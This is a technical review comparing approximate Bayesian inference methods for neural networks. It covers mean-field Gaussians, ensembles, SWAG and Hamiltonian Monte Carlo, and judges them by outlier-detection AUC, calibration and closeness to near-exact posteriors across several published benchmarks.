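In *Efficient Variational Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles for Outlier Detection*, Pawlowski, Jaques and Glocker (2017) fitted a mean-field Gaussian by minimising the forward KL divergence, so it should match the posterior's mean and variance for each weight. They estimated both from a single training run with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each training step so that the weights move through the posterior instead of settling at a peak. They used running averages, so they did not need to store the sampled weights.

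The experiment used MNIST for training and notMNIST letters as outliers. An input counted as an outlier if its disagreement score was more than three standard deviations above the mean score on a random training batch. The table shows classification accuracy when all methods used the same step-size schedule.

| Networks averaged | Standard ensemble | Dropout | Fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 61.4% | 76.0% |
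| 5 | 86.3% | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.9% | 76.1% |

Averaging more networks drawn from the fitted Gaussian barely changed accuracy because the networks were almost identical. Their disagreement was between 0.001 and 0.01, compared with 0.1 to 1 for dropout and the standard ensemble. The Gaussian detector still had high recall (it caught most outliers) and was only slightly worse than dropout overall. Both had low precision, the share of alarms that were correct. The standard ensemble had high recall and precision.

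A posterior with far too little function variance can still detect outliers if its disagreement is larger on them than on ordinary inputs, because the threshold scales with the disagreement on training images. If the mean disagreement on those images is 0.002 and its standard deviation is 0.001, the threshold is 0.005. Multiplying every disagreement by 100 would raise the threshold to 0.5 and produce the same alarms.

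The low precision is harder to explain. At most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold can flag at most a tenth of the training digits used to set it. If it flagged a similar share of the test digits, and letters and digits were equally common, a detector that flagged every letter would have a precision of at least 91%. A much lower precision would suggest that the test digits produced more disagreement than the training digits.

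These networks were also barely trained, with only 1,000 steps of 100 images, or about two passes through the data. When Pawlowski and colleagues switched to a noisy version of the Adam optimiser, the accuracy of ten averaged networks rose to 94.1% for the fitted Gaussian, 91.7% for dropout and 94.9% for the ensemble. Outlier detection got worse, with low precision for all three methods. The experiment shows that a tiny spread can carry useful information, but it is weak evidence of how fully trained networks would compare.

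### Calibration under growing corruption

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of uncertainty on corrupted data. It included dropout, ensembles of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and ordinary networks with and without temperature scaling. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested the methods on text and ad-click data.

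Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to corrupted data. Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence with a constant, and a constant that suits one distribution may not suit another. The method worked well on ordinary and mildly corrupted photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption grew. On shifted advertising data, its probabilities were worse than the unscaled network's.

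Variational inference did best on corrupted digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set. Its predictions on letters also had higher entropy than those of the other methods, most of which gave confident predictions. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration under strong corruption, and five networks gave most of the gain. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage does not come simply from having more weights.

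To get variational inference to work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues gave only one layer in each residual branch random weights, removed batch normalisation and tuned the starting values carefully. On the advertising data, the method performed so poorly that they left it out of the plots. Their results therefore reflect both the quality of the mean-field approximation and the difficulty of training it. Later optimisers such as IVON have made training easier.

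A network with only a Bayesian last layer did worse than an ordinary network on both corrupted CIFAR-10 images and house numbers. Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy on house numbers even though it uses only one network, but a temperature that raises entropy on house numbers also raises it on ordinary images. Ovadia and colleagues evaluated the methods on new datasets mainly with histograms of entropy and confidence, which show how uncertain each method is more clearly than how well it ranks outliers.

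### The 2020 benchmark and its changing conclusion

In *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020) trained wide residual networks on four image datasets and measured each network's AUC for detecting outliers from three other datasets. The table shows the AUC averaged over the three outlier datasets, with predictive entropy as the outlier score.

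| Training data | Ordinary network | Dropout | SWAG | Dirichlet prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.893 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.936 | 0.942 | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.930 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Average | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

SWAG beat the ordinary network in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Better classification does not fully explain this, because on Fashion-MNIST SWAG had a higher average AUC than the ordinary network despite its lower accuracy (93.8% versus 95.3%).

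The Dirichlet prior network predicts a distribution over class probabilities instead of having one over its weights. It learns to make this distribution narrow for ordinary images and flat for outliers, so it needs outliers during training. Its average AUC matched SWAG's, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 88.1%, against SWAG's 96.5%. Training on outliers did not always help. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the training outliers, its AUC on CIFAR-100 test images was 0.856, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.863. Mitros and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the classes of the two datasets.

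Mitros and colleagues changed the wording of their conclusion between versions, although the AUCs stayed the same. In the September 2020 abstract, they wrote that Bayesian models "on certain occasions marginally outperform" ordinary networks, and in the October version that these models "indeed outperform" them. The later wording fits SWAG, which raised the average AUC by 5.6 points, better than it fits dropout, which raised it by 2.4. It does not fit the joint energy model, the fourth method they tested, which had a lower average AUC than the ordinary network. One of their summary tables also overstates dropout's average relative gain, listing it as 6.48%, the same as for the Dirichlet prior network, when the individual results average 2.76%.

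Deliberately altered images were a much harder test. Mitros and colleagues added noise chosen to make the networks misclassify CIFAR-10 images, which reduced accuracy to below 2%. Using entropy to distinguish altered from clean images gave an AUC of 0.14 for the ordinary network, 0.37 for dropout and 0.74 for SWAG. An AUC below 0.5 means the altered images usually had lower entropy than the clean ones, so flagging images with high entropy would mostly have flagged clean images.

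### Small training sets

More recent tests cover cases where uncertainty about the weights should matter more. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah trained on at most 5,000 images and drew 500 sets of weights for each Bayesian prediction. They used Bayes by Backprop for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they took the prior from weights pretrained on ImageNet and compared the resulting Bayesian network with an ordinary network fine-tuned from the same kind of weights.

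They also tested outlier detectors that use the network's raw class scores, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The softmax keeps only the differences between raw scores, so 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2 and 0. This can discard useful information, since an unfamiliar input may produce low scores for every class. One detector flags inputs whose largest raw score is low. Another, a nearest-neighbour detector, measures the distance from an input's raw scores to those of nearby training examples. A variant also considers how much closer the input is to one class than to the others.

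The table gives AUCs averaged over four outlier datasets, for networks trained on 5,000 images. For the Bayesian networks, the last three detectors use the raw scores averaged over all weight samples.

| Detector | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Bayesian | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Disagreement | – | 0.953 | – | 0.687 |
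| Largest raw score | 0.761 | 0.964 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Nearest neighbours with classes | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

On MNIST, entropy detected outliers far better for the Bayesian network than for the ordinary one. But a simple nearest-neighbour detector raised the ordinary network's AUC from 0.794 to 0.922, closing almost four fifths of the gap. The ordinary network therefore already contained much of the information needed to recognise the outliers, but its entropy did not reflect it. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network's advantage was less than one point for entropy and two points for the largest raw score.

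The best Bayesian detectors also reveal little about the spread of the posterior, because they first average the raw scores of the sampled networks, which discards the differences between those networks. Two posteriors with the same average scores but very different function variance would give identical results. The higher AUC must therefore come from a better average rather than from disagreement between the networks.

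With smaller training sets, differences in accuracy make the networks' AUCs harder to compare. With 1,000 MNIST images, the average AUC for entropy was 0.918 for the Bayesian network and 0.733 for the standard network, but the Bayesian network was also more accurate (95.2% versus 88.3%). Inputs that a network misclassifies often have high entropy, so a less accurate network has more ordinary inputs with higher entropy than outliers. With 5,000 images, the accuracies were closer (97.9% and 97.0%), so accuracy is less likely to explain the difference in AUC.

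Disagreement performed almost as well as entropy on MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-10, where its AUC for detecting images of textures was only 0.564. Even so, a threshold that caught 95% of the textures wrongly flagged 55% of ordinary images, whereas random scores would have flagged 95%. Together, these results imply that nearly half of the ordinary images had less disagreement than almost every texture, while the rest had more than most textures.

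Raina and Schmah attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to using a simple Gaussian prior instead of the mixture of two Gaussians they used on MNIST. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because the dataset, network and pretraining changed along with the prior. The result still shows that disagreement is not always the best score for a Bayesian network, even though it is the score most directly related to uncertainty about the weights.

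### Correlated weights on three tasks

In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) compare Bayes by Backprop with a posterior that has correlated weights. They write each weight matrix as $W=AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have only a few columns, and fit independent Gaussians to the entries of both. Two weights that lead from different inputs to the same output share entries of $B$, so they can be correlated, as the two-weight regression requires.

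The experiments used three tasks, with outliers that a user might encounter. A network trained to predict deaths among adult intensive-care patients received records of newborns, one trained on air quality in Beijing received data from Guangzhou, and one trained on film reviews received news articles. The outlier score was the standard deviation of the prediction for air quality and disagreement for the other two tasks. The table shows the outlier AUC.

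| Method | Newborns | Guangzhou | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.770 | 0.492 | 0.622 |
| Low-rank posterior | 0.802 | 0.710 | 0.640 |
| Rank-1 factors | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.613 |
| SWAG | 0.634 | 0.585 | 0.613 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.738 | 0.730 | 0.657 |

The ordinary network's AUC of 0.500 is not a meaningful baseline, because a single network gives every input a score of zero. The table does not show whether any of these methods would beat the ordinary network's entropy or a nearest-neighbour detector.

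The comparison between Bayes by Backprop and the low-rank posterior is more informative. On air quality, the low-rank posterior raised the AUC from chance to 0.710 with about the same prediction error, so better predictions do not explain the gain. On the other tasks, the differences in AUC are small compared with the variation between runs. For newborns, Bayes by Backprop had a standard deviation of 0.051 over five runs. On film reviews, the low-rank network was also more accurate, at 80.6% against 75.2%.

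This is better evidence for correlated weights than the earlier comparisons on MNIST, but the two methods still differ in more than correlation. The low-rank form limits which weight matrices the network can represent, and placing the prior on $A$ and $B$ gives a different prior over $W$. Either change could affect how the network responds to outliers.

The air-quality task also shows that a poorly calibrated method can be the best at detecting outliers. The ensemble had the highest AUC for detecting data from Guangzhou, but its prediction intervals contained only 31% of the observed values in the Beijing data. Choosing a method by calibration would therefore have ruled it out. Bayes by Backprop's intervals contained 79% of the values, but its AUC was no better than chance. SWAG's intervals contained 97%, partly because they were much wider, and its AUC was 0.585.

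### What AUC can reveal about a posterior

A low AUC can reveal a fault that does not show up on ordinary test data. If two methods make about the same errors on ordinary data but one cannot separate the outliers, as on the air-quality task, then its uncertainty misses something that the other method captures. A high AUC is weaker evidence that a method's uncertainty is good, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

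*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) reports that in linear regression, mean-field inference overestimates the variance on ordinary data and underestimates it on outliers. In the two-weight regression, these errors reduce the AUC to 0.5. Smaller errors of the same kind can leave the AUC unchanged. If the variances were 0.4 on ordinary data and 0.8 on outliers, instead of the exact 0.2 and 3.8, the AUC would still be 1.

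Overlap between the outlier and training classes lowers the AUC even for a perfect posterior. If a share $o$ of the outliers look exactly like ordinary inputs, no detector can have an AUC above $1-o/2$, which is 0.9 for 20% overlap. SWAG's AUC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 was 0.986 on house numbers but 0.919 on CIFAR-100, whose classes partly overlap with those of CIFAR-10. The lower value therefore doesn't measure how much worse the posterior is near CIFAR-100 images.

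The choice of outliers can also change the result greatly. Raina and Schmah tested the entropy of an ordinary MNIST network on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The AUC was 0.15 after training on 500 digits, 0.86 after 1,000 and 0.72 after 5,000. On pictures of clothing, it rose from 0.52 to 0.68 to 0.79 over the same training sizes. With 500 training digits, the detector was close to chance on clothing, but on Omniglot it ranked most pairs of a digit and an outlier the wrong way round.

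Too few weight samples can make a good posterior look poor at detecting outliers. Suppose the network's output is normally distributed over the weight samples, with twice as much variance on outliers as on ordinary inputs. Ranking inputs by their exact variance gives an AUC of 1. Estimating each input's variance from separate draws gives an AUC of only 0.74 with 5 draws, 0.86 with 11 and above 0.999 with 101. The number of samples varies widely between published tests. Ovadia and colleagues drew 5 for text, 128 for photographs and 300 for digits, while Raina and Schmah drew 500.

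Tuning a detector on known outliers can hide a poor posterior approximation. Oliveira and colleagues trained their detector on the same unknown classes they tested it on, so it could compensate for uncertainty measures that would have worked badly with a fixed threshold. Changing the weight of the KL term is a less obvious form of tuning. Toure and Stephens note that raising this weight may improve outlier detection but worsen ordinary predictions. Raina and Schmah multiplied the KL term by 0.1 on MNIST, which overcounts the training examples. The resulting detector's high AUC is evidence that it works on the outliers tested, but not that the approximation is close to the posterior.

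## Comparing approximations with exact and near-exact posteriors

Measuring how close an approximation is to the posterior requires comparing its predictions with those of a reference posterior. Researchers use either the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network or samples from a real network's posterior drawn with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Both references have limits, since real networks have finite width and no test can prove that HMC has run for long enough.

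### A posterior with a formula

Before training, the output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of random terms, one for each hidden unit. If the prior variance of the output weights is inversely proportional to the number of units, the sum becomes normally distributed as the layer widens, by the central limit theorem. The outputs at any set of inputs are then jointly normal, which makes the random function a Gaussian process. Sheinkman and Wade credit Neal (1995) with this result and Matthews and colleagues (2018) with extending it to deeper networks (*The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025).

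A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the prior covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_x$ the list of kernel values between a new input $x$ and each training input, $y$ the list of training outputs and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With Gaussian noise and a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance of the function are

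$$m(x)=k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs, and outputs at inputs strongly correlated with $x$ tend to count for more. The variance is the prior variance, $k(x,x)$, minus a second term that measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the function at $x$. The inverse matrix accounts for noise and for overlap between examples, so nine copies of an example do not count as nine independent facts about the function. The variance depends on the training inputs but not on the training outputs.

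The two-weight regression is a Gaussian process with kernel $1.9(x_1x_1'+x_2x_2')$. Its prior variance is 3.8 at both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Conditioning on the data reduces the variance at the training input $(1,1)$ by 3.6, to 0.2. The variance at $(1,-1)$ stays at 3.8 because the kernel between the two inputs is zero.

For a network with hidden units, the kernel depends on the activation function. Take $H$ ReLU units with one input, standard normal incoming weights and biases, and output weights of variance $2/H$. As $H$ grows, the kernel approaches

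$$k(x,x')=\frac{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+x'^2)}}{\pi}\big[\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big],\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{1+xx'}{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+x'^2)}}.$$

With one training example at $x=-1$, another at $x=1$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula gives a function variance of about 0.01 at each example and 0.14 halfway between them. A one-hidden-layer network with a mean-field Gaussian posterior and the same variance at the examples could have a variance of at most 0.02 at the midpoint.

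The formula requires Gaussian noise, so it does not cover classifiers, and the time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of examples. The prior also fixes the kernel, so the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network do not learn features from the data. A gap between a finite network's $q$ and the Gaussian process could therefore come from the difference in width rather than from the approximation. Foong and colleagues ruled this out for their shallow networks by also running HMC.

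### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is the negative log-posterior, up to a constant:

$$U(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w).$$

The unknown evidence $p(D)$ only shifts the whole landscape up or down, so the method never needs it. The particle also has a momentum $r$, with one component for each weight, and a total energy of $E(w,r)=U(w)+\tfrac12\|r\|^2$. Each iteration has three steps:

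1. Draw a new momentum from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the particle's motion with $L$ small "leapfrog" steps of size $\epsilon$. Each one changes the momentum by $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$, moves the weights by $\epsilon r$, and changes the momentum by $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$ again at the new position.
3. Accept the final weights $w'$ with probability $\min\{1,\exp[E(w,r)-E(w',r')]\}$. Otherwise, keep the old weights as the next sample.

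Exact motion would conserve energy, so the method would accept every proposal. The finite steps introduce errors, but the accept-or-reject step corrects for them, so the samples approach the true posterior as the chain gets longer. Smaller steps reduce rejections but need more gradient evaluations.

Long trajectories help because they make successive samples less alike. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) recommends a length of $L\epsilon=\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the prior standard deviation of the weights. If the posterior were a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, the particle would make exactly a quarter-turn and end at a position that depended only on its random momentum. Real posteriors are more complicated, but in the paper's networks most weights had a posterior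 standard deviation close to the prior's.

To check convergence, researchers run several chains from different starting points and compute $\hat R$, which compares the variance of the pooled samples with the average variance within each chain. Values near 1 mean that the chains agree, and a common requirement is a value below 1.1. Suppose two long chains estimate the probability that an image shows a cat. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1 but one is centred on 0.45 and the other on 0.55, the version of $\hat R$ that Izmailov and colleagues use is about 1.75. Chains can pass this test without having converged, since they could all have missed the same region of the posterior.

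### Sixty million passes through CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network with 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, using 512 TPU chips. They left out data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function so that HMC would accept more proposals.

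With a prior variance of 0.2 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour. Each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. The experiment used three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, about 120,000 times the 500 passes used to train an ordinary network.

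$\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, and for 98% of those from a second network, which classified film reviews. The weights mixed less well. Most had a small $\hat R$, but some had a very large one, so the chains were not all sampling from the same distribution over weights. This matters less for prediction, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

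A single chain also produced a diverse set of functions. On some test images, the probability of the correct class varied between almost 0 and almost 1 from one sample to the next. Many of these samples were overconfident on their own, but their average was well calibrated. With the same total computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues infer that regions of high posterior probability connect many different solutions, so a sampler doesn't have to jump between isolated peaks to find them.

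### Which approximations came closest

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures of closeness to HMC. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation compares all the class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_c\big|\hat p_{\mathrm{HMC}}(c\mid x_i)-\hat p(c\mid x_i)\big|.$$

This measure ranges from 0, if all the probabilities are the same, to 1. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. SGLD is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the noisy form of training that Pawlowski and colleagues used to fit their Gaussian. The other two samplers add momentum, and one of them also varies its step size in cycles, using large steps to move between regions and small ones to sample. All three use minibatches and skip HMC's acceptance test, so they need much less computation than HMC, but their samples are biased.

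| Method | Error | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 10.4% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Ordinary network | 16.6% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 13.6% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 11.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 10.7% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGLD with momentum | 10.6% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 10.4% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

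The first row shows how much the reference varies: one HMC chain differs from the other two by 0.074, so the best sampler's 0.099 is closer to the practical limit than it looks. The mean-field Gaussian is closer to HMC than a single ordinary network, but further than the ensemble or any of the samplers. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble also beat SGLD on total variation, but SGLD is slightly ahead in their table.

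The comparison does not isolate the effect of independent weights. The mean-field Gaussian started from one trained network and covered the region around it, while the ensemble had 50 starting points. The ensemble also used 25,000 passes through the data, compared with 800 for the mean-field Gaussian. A mixture of 50 mean-field Gaussians would have better tested whether the missing correlations or the missing modes caused the gap.

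The methods rank differently on calibration. The ordinary network was overconfident and had the highest ECE, while the other methods had similar values. The ensemble and the mean-field Gaussian had the best calibration curves on CIFAR-10, better than HMC's. HMC was underconfident. The mean-field Gaussian was overconfident relative to HMC, the reference posterior, but still slightly underconfident relative to its own accuracy on the same images.

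*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* had already compared ensembles and variational inference with HMC on a small regression problem, and argued that ensembles were the better approximation. The 2020 paper used 200 HMC chains as its reference, but started each one from a network trained with SGD. If the chains did not move far from these starting points, the reference would have resembled an ensemble. The CIFAR-10 experiment is stronger evidence because its chains were much longer and Izmailov and colleagues checked how well they mixed.

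### The 2021 competition

A competition at NeurIPS 2021 scored entries by their closeness to HMC. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it drew hundreds of submissions and that all the winners used approximations with several modes. The organisers had planned to judge the smaller of the two tracks on diabetic eye disease, but according to the competition's website, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), they switched to CIFAR-10. The larger track added medical images from MedMNIST and regression tasks from UCI-Gap, whose training data have gaps.

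Shen and colleagues, whose team won, give the scores of the top three. The regression column uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation | Regression distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
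| Multi-SWAG | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

Multi-IVON combines several mean-field Gaussians fitted with an early version of IVON. It was closer to HMC than Multi-SWAG was on CIFAR-10 and regression, and about as close on MedMNIST, even though SWAG includes some correlations between weights. This suggests that an approximate posterior can ignore correlations within each mode and still do well if it covers several modes. However, the competition entries also differed in training, and Multi-SWAG included samples from SGLD. The CIFAR-10 scores are not comparable with those of Izmailov and colleagues because the competition used a different network.

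### Testing several predictions at once

Agreement and total variation compare predictions at one input at a time, so they don't measure whether a model accounts for correlations between its errors at different inputs. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands the same way up, but nobody knows which way. A single flip of either coin has a 50% chance of heads, but two flips of the second coin always match.

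A Bayesian network predicts the labels at $\tau$ inputs jointly by using the same sampled weights for all of them:

$$\hat p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau\mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p(y_t\mid x_t,w_m).$$

Suppose the second coin lands heads ten times in a row. A model that treats the coin as fair gives this run a probability of 1/1,024 and has a loss of 6.9 nats. A model that gives equal probability to "always heads" and "always tails" has a loss of only 0.7 nats. Both models have a loss of 0.7 nats on a single flip.

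The Neural Testbed generates classification problems with two inputs and two classes. For each problem, it draws a new random network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, which determines the true class probabilities. A method's loss is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to its own, averaged over many problems. Because the problems come from a known prior, exact Bayesian inference would have the lowest possible average loss. Any excess over that minimum is the average divergence from the exact predictive distribution. The Testbed can therefore rank methods by how close their predictions are to the exact posterior's without computing that posterior.

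| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss on one prediction | Loss on ten joint predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
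| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well on single predictions. Compared with the ordinary network's loss on ten joint predictions, the sampler's is 31% lower and Bayes by Backprop's is slightly higher. Random prior functions cut the ensemble's loss by a quarter, and a hypermodel, a kind of hypernetwork, does nearly as well. On CIFAR-10, the plain ensemble was clearly closer to HMC than the mean-field Gaussian was, but here it has only a small lead over Bayes by Backprop.

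Ranking the methods by ECE would almost reverse their order by joint loss, since the three with the lowest joint loss have the highest ECE. The joint loss matters because an agent that explores has to know which uncertainties one observation would resolve. In a test of sequential decisions, results correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single predictions.

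The problems are small, though, and the network that generated the data has the same design as the networks being tested, so the model is correct by construction. The sampler also needed orders of magnitude more computation than the methods it was compared with.

### When the mean-field Gaussian had better coverage

Sheinkman and Wade reached a less favourable view of HMC. They generated 500 training points from the curve $x^2\sin(10x)$ with added noise, and fitted networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units. They judged uncertainty by coverage, the share of true values that fall inside a model's 95% intervals. HMC had lower prediction errors than the mean-field Gaussian at every width, but its intervals for the underlying curve were too narrow. They found that the mean-field Gaussian offered a better balance of accuracy, coverage and computation with ReLU units. With 1,000 or more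 sigmoid units, the mean-field Gaussian returned to the prior, as Coker and colleagues had predicted.

The gap widened when the training set was 370 points from the middle of the range and the test set was 130 points outside it. HMC's coverage fell almost to zero. The mean-field Gaussian covered more of the test values, and an equally weighted average of ten mean-field fits covered even more.

This seems to clash with a regression experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, who fitted a network with three hidden layers to three clusters of points. HMC's predictions were uncertain away from the data, and its intervals contained the true function. Two chains gave almost identical predictions.

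Sheinkman and Wade suspect that their chains mixed poorly, but this is hard to judge because they do not report $\hat R$. HMC's accuracy did not improve as they added layers, and with ReLU units it got worse, which could be a sign of poor sampling in deep networks. But one of their tests suggests that a small network did not have this problem. They ran HMC ten times from different starting points on a network with 20 ReLU units, and averaging the runs hardly changed the error or the coverage. If the runs had been stuck in regions with different predictions, the average should have had wider intervals.

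The prior on the noise is another possible cause. Sheinkman and Wade gave the noise level a half-normal prior with a parameter of 0.001, while the parameter of the actual noise was 0.25. If both numbers are standard deviations, the prior strongly favours noise much smaller than the actual noise. Even if the network fitted the true curve perfectly, the most probable noise level given 500 points would be about 0.07. The model would then fit much of the noise as if it were signal, and its function variance near the data would be roughly 12 times too small. HMC would reproduce this fault, while a cruder approximation that fitted the data less closely might hide it. If the numbers are variances, the effect is mild, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.43 instead of 0.5. Sheinkman and Wade did not vary this prior, so its effect is untested. Izmailov and colleagues set the noise in their regression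 model to its true value.

Coverage depends on both the model and the approximation, and an approximation can raise it by being wider than the posterior. Sheinkman and Wade's formula also counts how many observed outputs fall inside the interval, even when the interval is for the noise-free curve. Suppose the posterior of the curve is correct and has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. The 95% interval for the curve would then contain only about 30% of the noisy observations, so low coverage by this formula does not show that HMC missed the posterior.

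The two papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Sheinkman and Wade show that a computationally intensive sampler does not guarantee good intervals. Izmailov and colleagues also found that HMC did badly on shifted inputs, in their case corrupted photographs. Neither result shows that the mean-field Gaussian is closer to the exact posterior.

### Radio galaxies and cheaper sampling

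*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2024) also uses HMC as a reference. Its network has 232,444 weights and sorts radio galaxies into two types, with only 584 images for training and 104 for testing. HMC took 170 hours on two graphics processors, while variational inference took 40 minutes on one.

| Method | Error | Uncertainty calibration error |
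|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.2% | 14.8 |
| HMC without data augmentation | 6.2% | 12.7 |
| Gaussian variational posterior | 3.9% | 12.8 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 8.9% | 23.8 |
| Dropout | 7.9% | 25.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 7.7% | 24.4 |

The last column measures the gap between predictive entropy and the error rate, so it differs from ECE. The variational posterior looks as good as HMC and much better than the ensemble. But Mohan and Scaife had to cool it to a temperature of 0.01 to get good predictions, whereas HMC needed no cooling. Its success therefore does not show that it approximates the posterior that HMC sampled. The difference in error between the variational posterior and HMC also amounts to less than one test image.

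Mohan and Scaife based their outlier scores on the size of the network's raw class scores. HMC and the variational posterior both separated optical images of galaxies from the radio images. Only HMC clearly separated radio galaxies seen by a different telescope, although these belonged to the same two types the network was trained to classify, and a user might prefer the network to classify them. Mohan and Scaife compared histograms and did not report AUC.

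Their HMC trajectories were about 30 times shorter than Izmailov and colleagues recommend. Keeping only every thousandth sample makes up for much of this, but they checked $\hat R$ only for the last layer's weights, so their reference is less reliable than the one for CIFAR-10. They also cite later evidence that single-mode methods can approximate the posterior better than deep ensembles, so the ensemble's lead over the mean-field Gaussian on CIFAR-10 may not extend to all single-mode methods.

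Sampling could take less computation if a fast substitute replaced most of the gradient evaluations. *Neural-Inspired Posterior Approximation (NIPA)* (2026) cites work that uses Gaussian processes or neural networks for this purpose. A substitute can guide the particle's motion while the acceptance test still uses the true posterior, so an inaccurate substitute leads to more rejections but does not bias the samples. On CIFAR-10, each proposal would then require one pass through the training data instead of 70,248, plus the computation needed to train and run the substitute. It is unclear whether a substitute could be accurate enough for trajectories of that length.

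### Why the rankings differ

Closeness to the posterior, error rate and outlier AUC depend on different features of the predictions. In the two-class example below, all three models choose the same class for every input, so they have the same error rate. The middle columns show each model's confidence in that class.

| | Confidence on ordinary inputs | Confidence on outliers | Total variation on ordinary inputs | Outlier AUC |
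|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Approximation A | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Approximation B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Approximation B is closer than approximation A to the exact posterior on both ordinary inputs and outliers. On outliers, its total variation distance from the exact posterior is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for A. Yet B cannot detect any outliers. A is overconfident on all inputs, but it is still less confident on outliers than on ordinary inputs.

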